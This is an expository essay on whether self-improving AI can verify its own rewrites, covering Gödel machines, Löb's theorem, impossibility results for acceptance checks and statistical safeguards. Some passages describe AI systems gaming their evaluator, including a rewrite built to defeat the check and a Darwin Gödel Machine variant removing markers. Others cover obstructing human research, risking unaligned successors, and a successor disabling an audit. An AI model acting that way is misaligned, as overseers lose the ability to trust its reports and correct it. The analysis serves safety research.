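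The argument is strongest for retraining and much weaker for ordinary code changes. When the search program replaces its slow index routine with a fast one that meets the same specification, it has little reason to expect its goals to change. Omohundro agreed that self-modification is risky, but concluded that agents would study themselves carefully and then go ahead, because a more efficient algorithm benefits them permanently. He even expected them to find ways around a built-in aversion to changing themselves, for example by building other agents to do the work.

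An agent may have reason to create a successor even if it is unsure whether the successor will share its goals. Suppose keeping the current version is worth 6 to the agent, a successor with the same goals is worth 9 and one with different goals is worth 1. If *p* is the probability that the successor shares the agent's goals, creating it is worth 9*p* + (1 − *p*), which exceeds 6 when *p* is above 62.5%. If the firm plans to replace the agent soon anyway, keeping the current version might be worth only 3, and the threshold falls to 25%. Salib acknowledges that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. He treats this as a reason for an AI to obstruct human research, but it could equally be a reason for the AI to risk creating its own successor.

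Competition might also push AI systems to improve even if each would rather wait, as Salib thinks it does with people. He replies that AI systems may find it easier to cooperate than people do, since there may be few of them and they could show each other their code. But reading the code would not reveal their goals if those goals are encoded in parameters that nobody can interpret, which is the same difficulty that made them cautious about improving.

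The argument also requires a realistic agent, because a hedonistic agent would not mind a change of goals and an ignorant one would not foresee its effects. Today's coding agents already do much of the work of building their successors, but they do it because people tell them to, so this is weak evidence about what an agent would choose for itself. Salib excludes systems that people use as tools in this way.

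He also limits his claim about hidden goals to current machine learning. An agent whose utility function is written out in its code, like the search program in these examples, could copy the function exactly. The agent would still need grounds to trust its successor's reasoning about how to act on that function.

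## Can an agent prove that a rewrite serves its objective?

An agent could require a mathematical proof before trusting its successor. The Gödel machine, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2003, adopts a rewrite only after proving that doing so has higher expected utility than continuing without it. It is named after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

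### How a Gödel machine decides to switch

A Gödel machine begins with two programs. One does the ordinary work, such as answering search queries, and need not do it well. The other looks for proofs about possible rewrites. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gives the second program six kinds of axiom, which are statements a proof may use without justifying them.

| Axioms about | What they state | In the search program |
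|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the computer's memory | What the "copy" instruction does |
| Rewards and costs | What each event or computation adds or subtracts | 1 for each document a lawyer finds, less a small cost for processor time |
| Environment | How the outside world may respond | The first disk has a 5% chance of failing in a year |
| Uncertainty | The usual rules of arithmetic and probability | How to average over failure and no failure |
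| Initial state | What the memory holds at the start | The program's full source code, including the proof searcher |
| Utility | What the machine should maximise | Expected total reward until the firm retires the program |

The initial-state axioms require the code to contain a description of itself. This is possible, though it seems circular, because the technique that lets a program print its own source code also works here.

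The usual utility function is the expected sum of future rewards:

*u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]*

where *s* is the state of the machine at time *t*, *Env* is the state of its environment, *r* is the reward at each step and *T* is the end of the machine's life. The machine then works as follows.

1. The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques. Each one can write a candidate rewrite and build a proof about it. It can add a line to the proof only through fixed instructions, such as "add this axiom" or "apply this rule to those two theorems", so no invalid step can get in.
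2. A proof technique can also read part of the memory and add what it finds to the proof, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.
3. A checking routine tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem, which has the form *u(switch at t₁) > u(do not switch at t₁)*.
4. If it is, and *t₁* has not yet passed, the machine sets a "switch bit" and hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

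*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) would call this acceptance check a "proof-carrying gate".

### In what sense the switch is optimal

The right-hand side of the target theorem is the value of continuing the search, including any better rewrite it may find later. Suppose on Monday the proof searcher finds a rewrite that would raise the value of the year from 98 to 99 but would delete the searcher. If the searcher is likely to find a rewrite worth 105 by Friday, the target theorem for Monday's rewrite is false, and the search continues. A check that accepted every improvement would have accepted Monday's rewrite.

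Schmidhuber's main theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, adopting a rewrite with a proven target theorem is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find another. He calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", but the comparison covers only what this searcher could find from these axioms, so the new program need not be the best possible.

A false axiom can lead to a valid proof of a bad rewrite. If the axioms put the annual chance of disk failure at 1% when it is really 5%, the machine could prove that it should delete its backups. Hibbard points out more generally that agents based on proof must still assume some prior distribution over environments. Their proofs establish only what follows from that assumption.

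The utility function matters just as much. The machine uses its present utility function to evaluate any replacement for that function, as in Omohundro's argument. If the present function rewards repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, and just repeat that action. Schmidhuber calls environments with such rewards "uninteresting".

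The theorem also needs consistent axioms, because anything can be proved from inconsistent ones, including a target theorem for any rewrite. Real hardware also has errors, and Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic version would treat its theorems as true with some probability.

### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Some target theorems have short proofs. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that starts with a very long set-up phase in an environment where pressing a lever always brings a reward. The machine can easily prove that it should stop setting up and press the lever. It also only has to show which of the two utilities is higher, not calculate them. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine may clearly be worth the moment it takes to install the change, whatever the exact gain.

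The search program has a harder task because it would have to prove something about lawyers, disks and everything its own searcher might discover next year. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and that some environments and utility functions allow no target theorem.

Even a proof that exists may take too long to find. The searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to their initial probability, which falls exponentially with length. If there are 20 possible instructions and the right technique is 10 instructions long, that technique gets about one part in 10 trillion of the searcher's time. If it needs a million steps and the computer performs a billion a second, the search takes on the order of 300 years. Schmidhuber proves that the search is as fast as possible up to a constant factor, but in this example the constant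 is about 10 trillion. The machine could rewrite its searcher to reduce the delay, but it would first have to find a proof for that rewrite. He ends the paper by asking which useful theorems designers should add at the start so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them.

In 2011, Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber described a virtual machine they had built to run a first implementation of the Gödel machine. There seems to be no published case of a Gödel machine that proved and adopted a substantial improvement to itself.

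Engineers adopt useful rewrites without proofs because they can test them and reverse their mistakes. This counts against Schmidhuber's argument that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". His own earlier success-story algorithm also did without proofs. It let a learner modify itself, measured the reward that followed, and undid changes that had not been followed by faster reward over the learner's lifetime. Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but he reports that learners using the older method solved a complex task.

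### A language model that can read itself

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a July 2026 preprint by Zhang and colleagues, connects the Gödel machine with current AI. The researchers use Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain and use its own source code, to construct a program that simulates its own code inside a virtual machine before changing it. They claim that this program is equivalent to a Gödel machine under a definition they call rewrite-equivalence, and that Schmidhuber's optimality theorem therefore applies to it.

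If so, the theorem's conditions also apply. One of them is the need for axioms about the outside world, which source code alone cannot provide. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement.

The researchers do not claim that today's language models meet the definition. To meet it, a bare model would need an adequate description of its own parameters and of the machinery that runs them, and the authority to change both. The researchers find only "quasi-introspection" in current models, such as some ability to monitor their own answers. They suggest that the models' incomplete access to themselves and limited computational depth may be among the obstacles.

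Zhang and colleagues' broader hypothesis is that introspection may mark a threshold for self-improvement. They draw an analogy with John von Neumann's idea, from the late 1940s, that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build equally or more complex ones. They acknowledge that nobody has a single measure of a language model's complexity that could be used to locate such a threshold. They also report that self-improving systems in practice have replaced proof with statistical tests.

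### Löb's theorem

A Gödel machine must also consider how its successor will reason, and here a result from logic gets in the way. Let *T* be a formal theory that can express ordinary arithmetic, and let □*A* stand for "*T* proves *A*". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

*if T ⊢ (□A → A), then T ⊢ A*

where ⊢ means "proves". In words, a theory can prove "if this theory proves *A*, then *A* is true" only when it already proves *A*.

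This is surprising, because anyone who trusts *T* would accept that implication for every *A*. The proof uses a self-referential sentence *L*, equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *A*".

1. If *T* proves *L*, it proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *A*". It can also verify its own proof of *L*, so it proves *A*. *T* can follow this argument, so it proves □*L* → □*A*.
2. By assumption, *T* proves □*A* → *A*. Combining the two, it proves □*L* → *A*.
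3. That is what *L* states, so *T* proves *L*.
4. *T* can verify this proof as well, so it proves □*L*. With step 2, it proves *A*.

Let *A* be "deleting the backup routine serves the firm's objective". If the search program's theory included the principle that *A* is true if it is provable, the program could use the argument above to prove *A* without using any facts about disks. If *A* is instead "0 = 1", a theory that proves this principle also proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent. Therefore, no consistent theory of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

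### Approving a successor that uses the same theory

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff drafted a paper on self-modifying AI. The forum post announcing it, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals. This is called "tiling" because it creates a repeating pattern.

Suppose the search program takes an action *b* only if *T* proves *b* → *G*, where *G* is "the index survives the year". It is evaluating whether to install a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory.

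If the successor is more capable, the search program can't predict what it will do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses its title to mean reasoning about an agent, especially one like yourself, whose exact outputs you can't predict. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched, so they had good reason to believe its moves would be aimed at winning. The search program must prove something about every action its successor might take, without being able to predict which one it will take.

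1. The successor will take an action *b* only if *T* proves *b* → *G*. The program can read this in the successor's code.
2. So whatever *b* the successor takes, *T* proves *b* → *G*.
3. Therefore *b* → *G* is true, and the index survives.

The third step fails because it requires *T* to prove □(*b* → *G*) → (*b* → *G*) for every *b*. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove *b* → *G* for every *b*, including "erase both disks", and the acceptance check would approve anything. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, prevents the program from approving even an exact copy of itself on these grounds.

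Hibbard points out that these agents do not maximise utility, since they need only a proof that an action achieves a goal. The difficulty still affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber writes that a target theorem automatically covers all later self-changes that the rewrite affects. But if the rewrite keeps the proof searcher, the rewrite's value depends partly on whether the changes the searcher approves later will be good. The machine has to prove that they will be without assuming that its own proofs are true. A faster searcher, for example, may be valuable mainly because it finds rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are good.

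Ordinary code changes usually avoid the problem. When the search program replaces its index routine, the new routine only looks up words, so the program doesn't have to reason about another system's proofs. Some critics therefore doubt that the obstacle matters in practice. An agent can choose successors that are easy to analyse, such as those whose possible states can be sorted into a finite number of groups, and then check every possible move between groups. Engineers have verified complex software with such methods.

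Defenders reply that the first version cannot analyse the millionth in this way, because the millionth's predecessor will have designed it using methods the first version doesn't understand. The first version can only reason that each version will build safe successors because its predecessor did, but the obstacle blocks that reasoning. So the critics' case is stronger for a system whose successors stay simple enough to inspect, while the defenders' case is stronger for a system that keeps redesigning how it reasons. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the tiling problem as one case of delegation, another being a person building an AI to help with human goals. It adds that an agent may not fully understand its own goals, so an honest successor could still pursue the wrong ones.

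### Trust that runs down

An agent can prove that a theory weaker than its own is sound. Let *T₀* be the original theory, and let *T₁* be *T₀* plus the principle that whatever *T₀* proves is true. *T₂* adds the same principle about *T₁*, and so on. A version that uses *T₃* can approve a successor that uses *T₂*, which can approve one that uses *T₁*, which can approve one that uses *T₀*. The version that uses *T₀* cannot approve any successor that also relies on *T₀*.

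If the firm started its program at *T₃₆₅* and the program rewrote itself every night, it would run out of successors it could trust in a year. Logicians can define a theory above all of these that proves the soundness of every *Tₙ*. A program that started there would still have to choose a particular *n* for its successor, and *n* would then fall with each rewrite. Each version can also prove less than the one before it, although the rewrites were meant to improve the program.

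Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered two ways to continue the sequence of agents indefinitely. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), both ways let each agent justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start.

One of the two, roughly speaking, keeps the countdown but starts it from a number *κ* whose value the theory leaves unspecified. An agent accepts its successor's conclusions with *κ* − 1 in place of *κ*. Because the code never contains a particular number, parent and successor can be identical. However, the agent proves only that its goal holds for some finite stretch of unknown length, and the firm would want a stronger guarantee for its index.

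An agent cannot fully vouch for its successor's theory if it uses the same theory itself. If one theory proves that another is consistent, the second cannot contain the first. Otherwise, the second would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. The agent must therefore give its successor a different theory, accept a weaker kind of trust, or restrict what the successor may do.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* explores the last option, in which the successor may think but not act. If the successor supplies a complete proof that an action is safe, the parent can prove the result itself by checking each line, without relying on a general principle that the successor's proofs are sound. For a self-modifying program, this could mean limiting which parts of the code it may rewrite. The search program could redesign how it looks for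 improvements, while the code that checks proofs and adopts rewrites stayed the same. The firm would be unable to improve the checker, and every action would have to wait for the checker to verify its proof.

### Successors that keep putting things off

Too much trust causes a different problem. Suppose the search program must make one full backup, with no deadline, and could somehow trust its successors without limit. Tonight's version could install a successor and make no backup, reasoning that the successor will act only if it has proved that the backup will eventually happen. Tomorrow's version could do the same. If every later version does too, the backup never happens, although each version has proved that it will. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox in 2013. A countdown prevents it because the last version with any trust left cannot pass the job on.

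In *Vingean Reflection* (January 2015), Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent could reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. They argue that standard expected-utility theory does not solve this problem, because it models an agent that can work out the consequences of each option, which here would include everything the smarter successor does. They review work on agents that use formal proofs, which they consider the best available model of abstract reasoning about a smarter successor, though they think it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proof. Because the agents studied are simplified, the results do not directly guarantee anything about systems that people could build.

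Another possibility is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences. In S4 and S5, which are logics of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and Löb's theorem rules out this principle. KD45, a logic of belief, allows false beliefs but not contradictory ones. Banning contradictory beliefs still makes the logic inconsistent, because it amounts to accepting □*A* → *A* when *A* is "0 = 1".

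The paper presents two logics that avoid the obstacle while keeping what it describes as a defensible model of human-like knowledge and belief. Any such logic must weaken either the trust or one of the assumptions behind Löb's theorem, such as the assumption that an agent knows whatever it can prove.

### Is tested trust enough?

People rely on compilers, calculators and colleagues without proving them sound. The search program could similarly assign a high probability to its successor's reasoning being right. It could then use expected utility, as before, to decide whether to adopt the successor, without proving anything about its own soundness.

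Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They add that he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next. Their paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before seeing its evidence.

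One practical reason to prefer this direction, according to Hibbard, is that AI's recent successes came after the field moved from logic to statistical learning. That is good evidence about how capable systems will work, but weaker evidence that they will keep their objectives through a long series of rewrites, because small risks accumulate. If each rewrite independently has a chance *q* of corrupting the objective, the objective survives *n* rewrites with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

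| Chance of corruption per rewrite | Survives 1,000 rewrites | Survives 1 million rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Practically never |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99% |

Tests alone could hardly establish the lowest rate. To be 95% confident that it was below 1 in 100 million, engineers would need about 300 million trial rewrites with no corruptions. Supporters of proof similarly argue that a person who could edit their own mind through billions of small changes, using careful but fallible judgement, would probably either end up with different values or stop long before finishing. Nobody has shown that human reasoning is reliable enough for that many edits, even if Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it.

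The table assumes that nobody repairs a corrupted objective. If an independent audit caught and reversed 99% of corruptions before they affected later rewrites, a corruption rate of 1 in 1,000 would become an effective rate of 1 in 100,000. This benefit would disappear if a successor could hide its faults or disable the audit.

Proof would not eliminate the risk either. Memory errors can corrupt a proof checker, and the specification may be wrong. These faults need not be independent across versions. If the axioms give the wrong rate of disk failure, every version that uses them may make the same mistake about its backups, even if all their proofs are valid.

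## Can any automatic check tell whether a rewrite is an improvement?

The Löbian obstacle limits agents that judge their successors by proof, but a more general limit applies to every kind of automatic check. Suppose the law firm wants an acceptance check that works without people and never makes a mistake. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such check exists for programs in general, even if the firm has defined "improvement" exactly.

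Let *J(p)* be the true score of program *p*, which may be impossible to compute. Let *V(p, q)* be the check's verdict on replacing *p* with *q*, where 1 means accept and 0 means reject. The check must always finish. The firm wants it to have two properties:

- **Soundness.** If *V(p, q)* = 1, then *J(q)* > *J(p)*. In other words, every rewrite the check accepts is an improvement.
- **Completeness.** If *J(q)* > *J(p)*, then *V(p, q)* = 1. In other words, the check accepts every improvement.

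Either property is easy to get alone. A check that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete.

### A rewrite that consults the check

The proof gives a program a score of 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. The current program *p* outputs 0, so it scores 0. The proposed rewrite *q* works as follows.

1. It runs the check on the proposal to replace *p* with *q*.
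2. If the check accepts, *q* outputs 0.
3. If the check rejects, *q* outputs 1.

*q* needs its own source code to run the first step, and Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program obtain it. The check always finishes, so *q* does too, and there are only two possible outcomes. If the check accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0 and is no better than *p*, so the check is unsound. If the check rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1 and the check has missed an improvement.

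A rewrite of the search program could do the same by including a copy of the firm's acceptance check. It would run this copy on itself, then return the right documents if the check rejected it and nothing if the check accepted it. An engineer who read the code would notice the trick. But if the firm added a rule to catch this rewrite, another rewrite could include a copy of the new check.

The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's outputs, as long as some program scores higher than another. This version of the theorem does not cover speed, because two programs can return the same documents at different speeds.

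### Searching, flipping coins and keeping secrets

The firm might instead ask for a search procedure that looks through a list of proposals and returns one improvement if the list contains any. This is a weaker requirement than judging every rewrite correctly, and the procedure could even read the code that generates the list.

Moser and colleagues prove that this is impossible too. In their proof, every program on the list is a copy of the current one, except for one candidate. That candidate runs the search procedure, then behaves badly if the procedure chooses it and well otherwise. The procedure therefore either chooses a program that is no better than the current one or misses the only improvement on the list.

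Random choices don't help either. Suppose a check flips coins and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time. If the check always finishes, however the coins land, an ordinary program can try every possible sequence of flips and calculate the exact probability that the check accepts. The program would always be right if it accepted whenever that probability was at least one half, but the first theorem rules this out.

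Keeping the check secret makes it harder to construct a rewrite that defeats it, but such a rewrite still exists. Secrecy also becomes less effective with use, because a system that sees which of its proposals pass can learn to predict the results. The theorems apply only to fully automatic procedures, so they do not cover a check that consults a person.

### What a time limit restores

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by setting limits in advance. The search procedure considers at most *B* proposals, gives the generator a fixed time to produce each one, and runs each for at most *T* steps. It scores each program by its output within those *T* steps. It can then test the proposals in turn and return the first that beats the current version. If any proposal within the limits does so, the procedure will find one.

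The earlier trick now fails because the candidate would have to run the whole procedure, which takes more than *T* steps. The candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

The guarantee covers only the time-limited score, which can rise while the true score falls. Suppose the firm tests ten kinds of search and allows one second for each. The original program gets all ten right but takes two seconds on each, so its test score is 0. Each rewrite makes one kind of search fast and breaks another.

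| Rewrites accepted | Right within a second (test score) | Right but slower | Wrong | Right in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Every rewrite raises the test score by 1 and lowers the true score by 1. No program consults the check or tries to deceive anyone. Comparing each version with the original stops the cycles described earlier, but it doesn't help here, because the last version scores 5 on the same test and the original scores 0.

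Running the tests again with a three-second limit would reveal the loss. Moser and colleagues recommend a short limit for routine checks and a longer one from time to time. They do not say how fast the true score could fall if the system learned when the longer tests took place.

Whether the true score falls in this example depends on how long the lawyers will wait for an answer. If they give up on any search that takes more than a second, slow answers are worthless to them and every rewrite is an improvement. The firm has to decide whether slow answers have any value before it can say which column is the objective.

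### How much the theorems rule out

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Rice's theorem covers the property "scores higher than the current program" when the current program is fixed. The newer paper adds an explicit rewrite that defeats the check, the result about searching, and the conditions that restore a guarantee. The researchers also formalised their three main theorems in Lean.

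The proofs are sound, but the problem may rarely arise in practice. The rewrite in the proof is constructed only to contradict the check, and a coding agent would rarely have a reason to write one. Moser and colleagues see it as the formal counterpart of a system that games its evaluator. But the Darwin Gödel Machine variant that removed the markers for invented tool use exploited a flaw in its scoring function that a better function would have fixed. The theorem describes a failure that would remain even after the firm had fixed every such flaw, so the known cases of gaming are weak evidence that it occurs in practice.

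The theorem also rules out only checks that are both sound and complete. A check that accepts a rewrite only with a valid proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does, is sound if its proof system is. Moser and colleagues show that such a check must miss infinitely many real improvements. A program could list all the provable improvements by working through every possible proof, but no program can list all the real ones. For example, any program that outputs 1 is an improvement on one that runs forever, but no amount of running the second program can establish that it will never stop.

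Missing infinitely many improvements may do the firm very little harm. The firm only needs enough good rewrites to pass the check, and the fast index routine would pass with a fairly simple proof that it meets the specification.

### Whether safety survives the next rewrite

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reaches a stronger conclusion. It considers whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next self-modification. No algorithm can answer this for every system, because Rice's theorem also applies to the property of staying safe after the next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an automatic safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped evolving, and that such a system is no longer general.

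Real computers are finite, so a verifier could in principle check every state, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that this can take an impractical amount of computation. A computer with one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible memory states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 also implies that no algorithm can establish every property that holds across all finite machines.

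Engineers can still build a particular system that is easy to check, even though no algorithm works for every system. If the search program adopts only rewrites with a proof that they meet the index specification, all its later versions will meet it too. They can still change in other ways, such as the order in which they return documents. Gumbau Mezquita counts such proof requirements among the "mandatory structural sacrifices" of containment because they restrict how the system may change, but the sacrifice is small for a document search program.

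Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first. To audit a general system in every case, the supervisor would have to be just as general, and would then need a supervisor of its own. This objection is fair if the supervisor must work everything out for itself, but weaker if the system has to supply a proof with each rewrite, because a simple proof checker can verify the proof.

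### Knowing when to stop testing

A related problem is how a system could know that it has run enough tests. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) studies a learner that asks a teacher yes-or-no questions and tries to determine when it can manage without the teacher.

In one example, the learner knows that the teacher picks some of the last three binary digits of a number, adds them up, and answers "yes" if the total is odd. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and the answers are no, yes and yes. These answers fit both a rule that adds the last two digits and a rule that uses only the third digit from the right. The two rules give different answers for 1, so the learner still needs the teacher.

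The question about 6 was redundant because its answer follows from the other two answers. If the learner had asked about 1 instead, three questions would have determined the rule for every number. In general, the learner can stop once its questions cover every independent direction in which the possible rules can differ.

That guarantee requires a description of the possible rules and a finite set of questions known to tell them apart. Lu proves that no ordinary algorithm can produce such a set for every collection of programs, even when each collection contains only two. The algorithm can try inputs until it finds one on which the two programs disagree, but if they always agree, it may search forever without establishing that they do. Many particular pairs are still easy to compare, and Lu does not claim a limit on how much systems can improve in practice.

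In the experiments, when nearly all inputs were of common kinds, the learner could dismiss its teacher far more often if it had to be right about only most inputs rather than all of them. A rule that allowed up to 2% error let it do so in 90.7% of trials, with an average error of about 0.3%. When it waited for ordinary inputs to settle every case, it dismissed the teacher in only 4.8% of trials, because the rare kinds seldom appeared. Dismissing the teacher once the learner's predictions stopped changing was riskier. In one condition, the learner did this while its error was still above 2% in 193 of 600 trials.

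### Testing a successor's ability to build successors

In the 2009 comments on *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, one participant suggested that an AI could write its successor, test it on a virtual machine, and only then shut itself down and start the new version. rwallace thought this promising for many purposes, but not for recursive self-improvement, because version *N* + 1 most needs to be good at creating version *N* + 2. To test that ability, version *N* would have to judge version *N* + 2, whose quality depends on whether it could create a good version *N* + 3, and so on without end.

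One participant replied that a test can use a different task that draws on the same abilities. Version *N* could ask its successor to write programs that version *N* finds difficult to write but can check. If the successor writes these programs precisely, it will probably also be precise when it works on its own code. The participant also suggested adding puzzles that version *N* can't solve but whose answers it can verify.

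Testing on stand-in tasks breaks the regress if ability on those tasks predicts ability to build good successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine results suggest that an agent's own test score predicts this ability only weakly, and that adding its descendants' scores helps. A system can therefore learn something about an agent's ability to build good successors by testing a few generations, without following the regress to its end.

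Testing many generations of every candidate soon becomes impractical. If each version had ten possible successors, the sixth generation alone would contain a million programs. Stand-in tasks also measure what a successor can do, not what it will try to do, so a successor that writes excellent code could still remove the backups.

### The luckiest of a hundred rewrites

Even a fair test misleads when a system uses it to choose among many rewrites. Suppose the search program drafts 100 rewrites, none of which makes it better or worse. It compares each with the current version on a sample of searches, and chance makes the measured difference vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the top scorer of the 100 will appear about 5 points better than the current version on average. With 10 rewrites, the figure is about 3 points, and with 1,000 it is about 6.5.

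If the program tests the winner again on new searches, the apparent gain will average zero. The program can't reuse the original searches, because the rewrite won partly through luck on them.

The same noise can hide a real improvement. If one of the 100 rewrites gains 3 points and the others gain nothing, it will score highest only about 18% of the time. Retesting the top few, rather than just the winner, would make the real improvement more likely to be found.

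Errors also accumulate when the program tests one rewrite after another. Suppose it tests 50 worthless rewrites, and each test has a 5% chance of accepting a worthless one. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

*1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%*

and the program will accept 2.5 worthless rewrites on average. If the firm lowers the error rate to 0.1% for each test, the chance of any false acceptance is at most 50 × 0.1% = 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

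The stricter standard requires more evidence, though perhaps less than expected. Under a standard formula for one simple test, about 53,000 paired searches are enough to detect a real gain of 2 percentage points nine times out of ten at a 5% error rate, and about 86,000 are enough at 0.1%. Making each false acceptance fifty times less likely therefore takes about 63% more searches.

### An error budget for every rewrite

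*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into an acceptance check. The system replaces the Gödel machine's proof with statistical evidence that a rewrite scores higher than the current version. The firm chooses a total error budget *δ*, such as 5%, for the program's whole life. Each test *k* receives a share *αₖ*, and the shares can total at most *δ*.

1. The system proposes rewrites and may compare them on development data.
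2. It selects one and freezes it, along with the current version, the scoring rule and the statistical test.
3. It reserves *αₖ* before it sees any results.
4. It compares the two versions on separate confirmation data, and adopts the rewrite only if the evidence is strong enough for an error rate of *αₖ*.
5. It records the share as spent, even if the rewrite fails.

If each test is valid given everything that happened before it, the chance of ever accepting a rewrite that is no better is at most *δ*, even if the tests aren't independent.

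A firm that plans exactly 50 tests can give each one 0.1%, as above. If it doesn't know how many it will run, it can give the *k*th test *αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]*, where *δ* is the total budget. With a budget of 5%, the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%.

The drawback is that later tests need stronger evidence. In one calculation, a test limited to 512 observations detected a modest gain 28.7% of the time at a 5% error rate, but only 4.6% of the time at the error rate allowed for the tenth test. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence available to each test stays limited in a certain way, the expected number of accepted rewrites over the system's life is finite. A program meant to keep improving would have to collect more evidence as it went on.

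In their main simulation, a program estimated the areas under 36 curves and could change how finely it divided them. The score was the share of estimates within 0.001 of the right answer. The researchers ran each acceptance rule 2,000 times, for 40 rounds each time.

| Acceptance rule | Runs that accepted a useless or harmful change | Average final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
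| Screening, then confirmation at 5% per test | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then confirmation within a 5% total budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

The benefit here came from confirmation, and the total budget had only drawbacks. In a second set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%, but almost all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect. The system also rejected more useful changes, so it ended with a lower score in all four settings. The budget is therefore most useful when a false acceptance would do serious damage.

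Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The first proposed version gained 11.7 percentage points on the development data and 11.9 on the confirmation data, so the system adopted it. The next version gained 0.43 points on the development data but lost 0.02 on the confirmation data, so the system rejected it. In a final check on other images, the rejected version scored only 0.04 points higher than the current one, so most of its gain on the development data was probably luck. These two decisions show that the procedure can run, but they are too few to establish how often it would go wrong over many rewrites.

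The idea of approving software updates statistically predates Wu and colleagues, who cite 2021 work by Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon on medical prediction models. If regulators require only that each update be not much worse than the last approved version, the software can get steadily worse over a series of approvals, an effect known as "bio-creep". Requiring a real improvement each time prevents the measured score from declining in this way.

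But the guarantee applies only to that score. If the firm scored rewrites only on speed, testing more searches would strengthen the evidence for deleting the backups.

### Limiting what the program can become

The firm may have only a thousand searches with answers that lawyers have marked, so it would want to reuse them. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, show that reuse can be safe if the firm limits the range of models the program can reach.

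The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, or capacity, measures the range of labelings a family of models can produce. It is the largest number of examples for which the family can match every possible set of yes-or-no labels. Suppose a program judges whether a document is relevant by putting a single measurement into a polynomial and checking whether the result is positive. The family of polynomials of degree *d* has capacity *d* + 1.

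Now suppose the program may raise the degree whenever this improves its score on the marked examples. At degree 999, it can match any labels, even random ones, on 1,000 examples if no two have the same measurement. A perfect score on those examples is then no evidence that it will judge the next document correctly, even though every increase in degree looked like an improvement.

The main theorem concerns the guarantee that, whatever the distribution of examples, a learner given enough of them has a high probability of coming close to the best model in its family. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if all the models it could ever reach, taken together, have limited capacity.

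Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough. A program that uses one fixed rule at a time has zero capacity at every step. But if it is allowed to switch to any rule, the rules it can reach have unlimited capacity together, and it can still choose one that happens to match the marked examples.

Their proposed check has two conditions. A rewrite must stay within a family of models that the firm fixed beforehand, with capacity at most *K*. It must also reduce the error on the marked examples by at least *2ε + τ*, where *τ* is the smallest improvement worth having and *ε* allows for chance. Up to a constant factor,

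*ε ≈ √( (K + ln(1/δ)) / n )*

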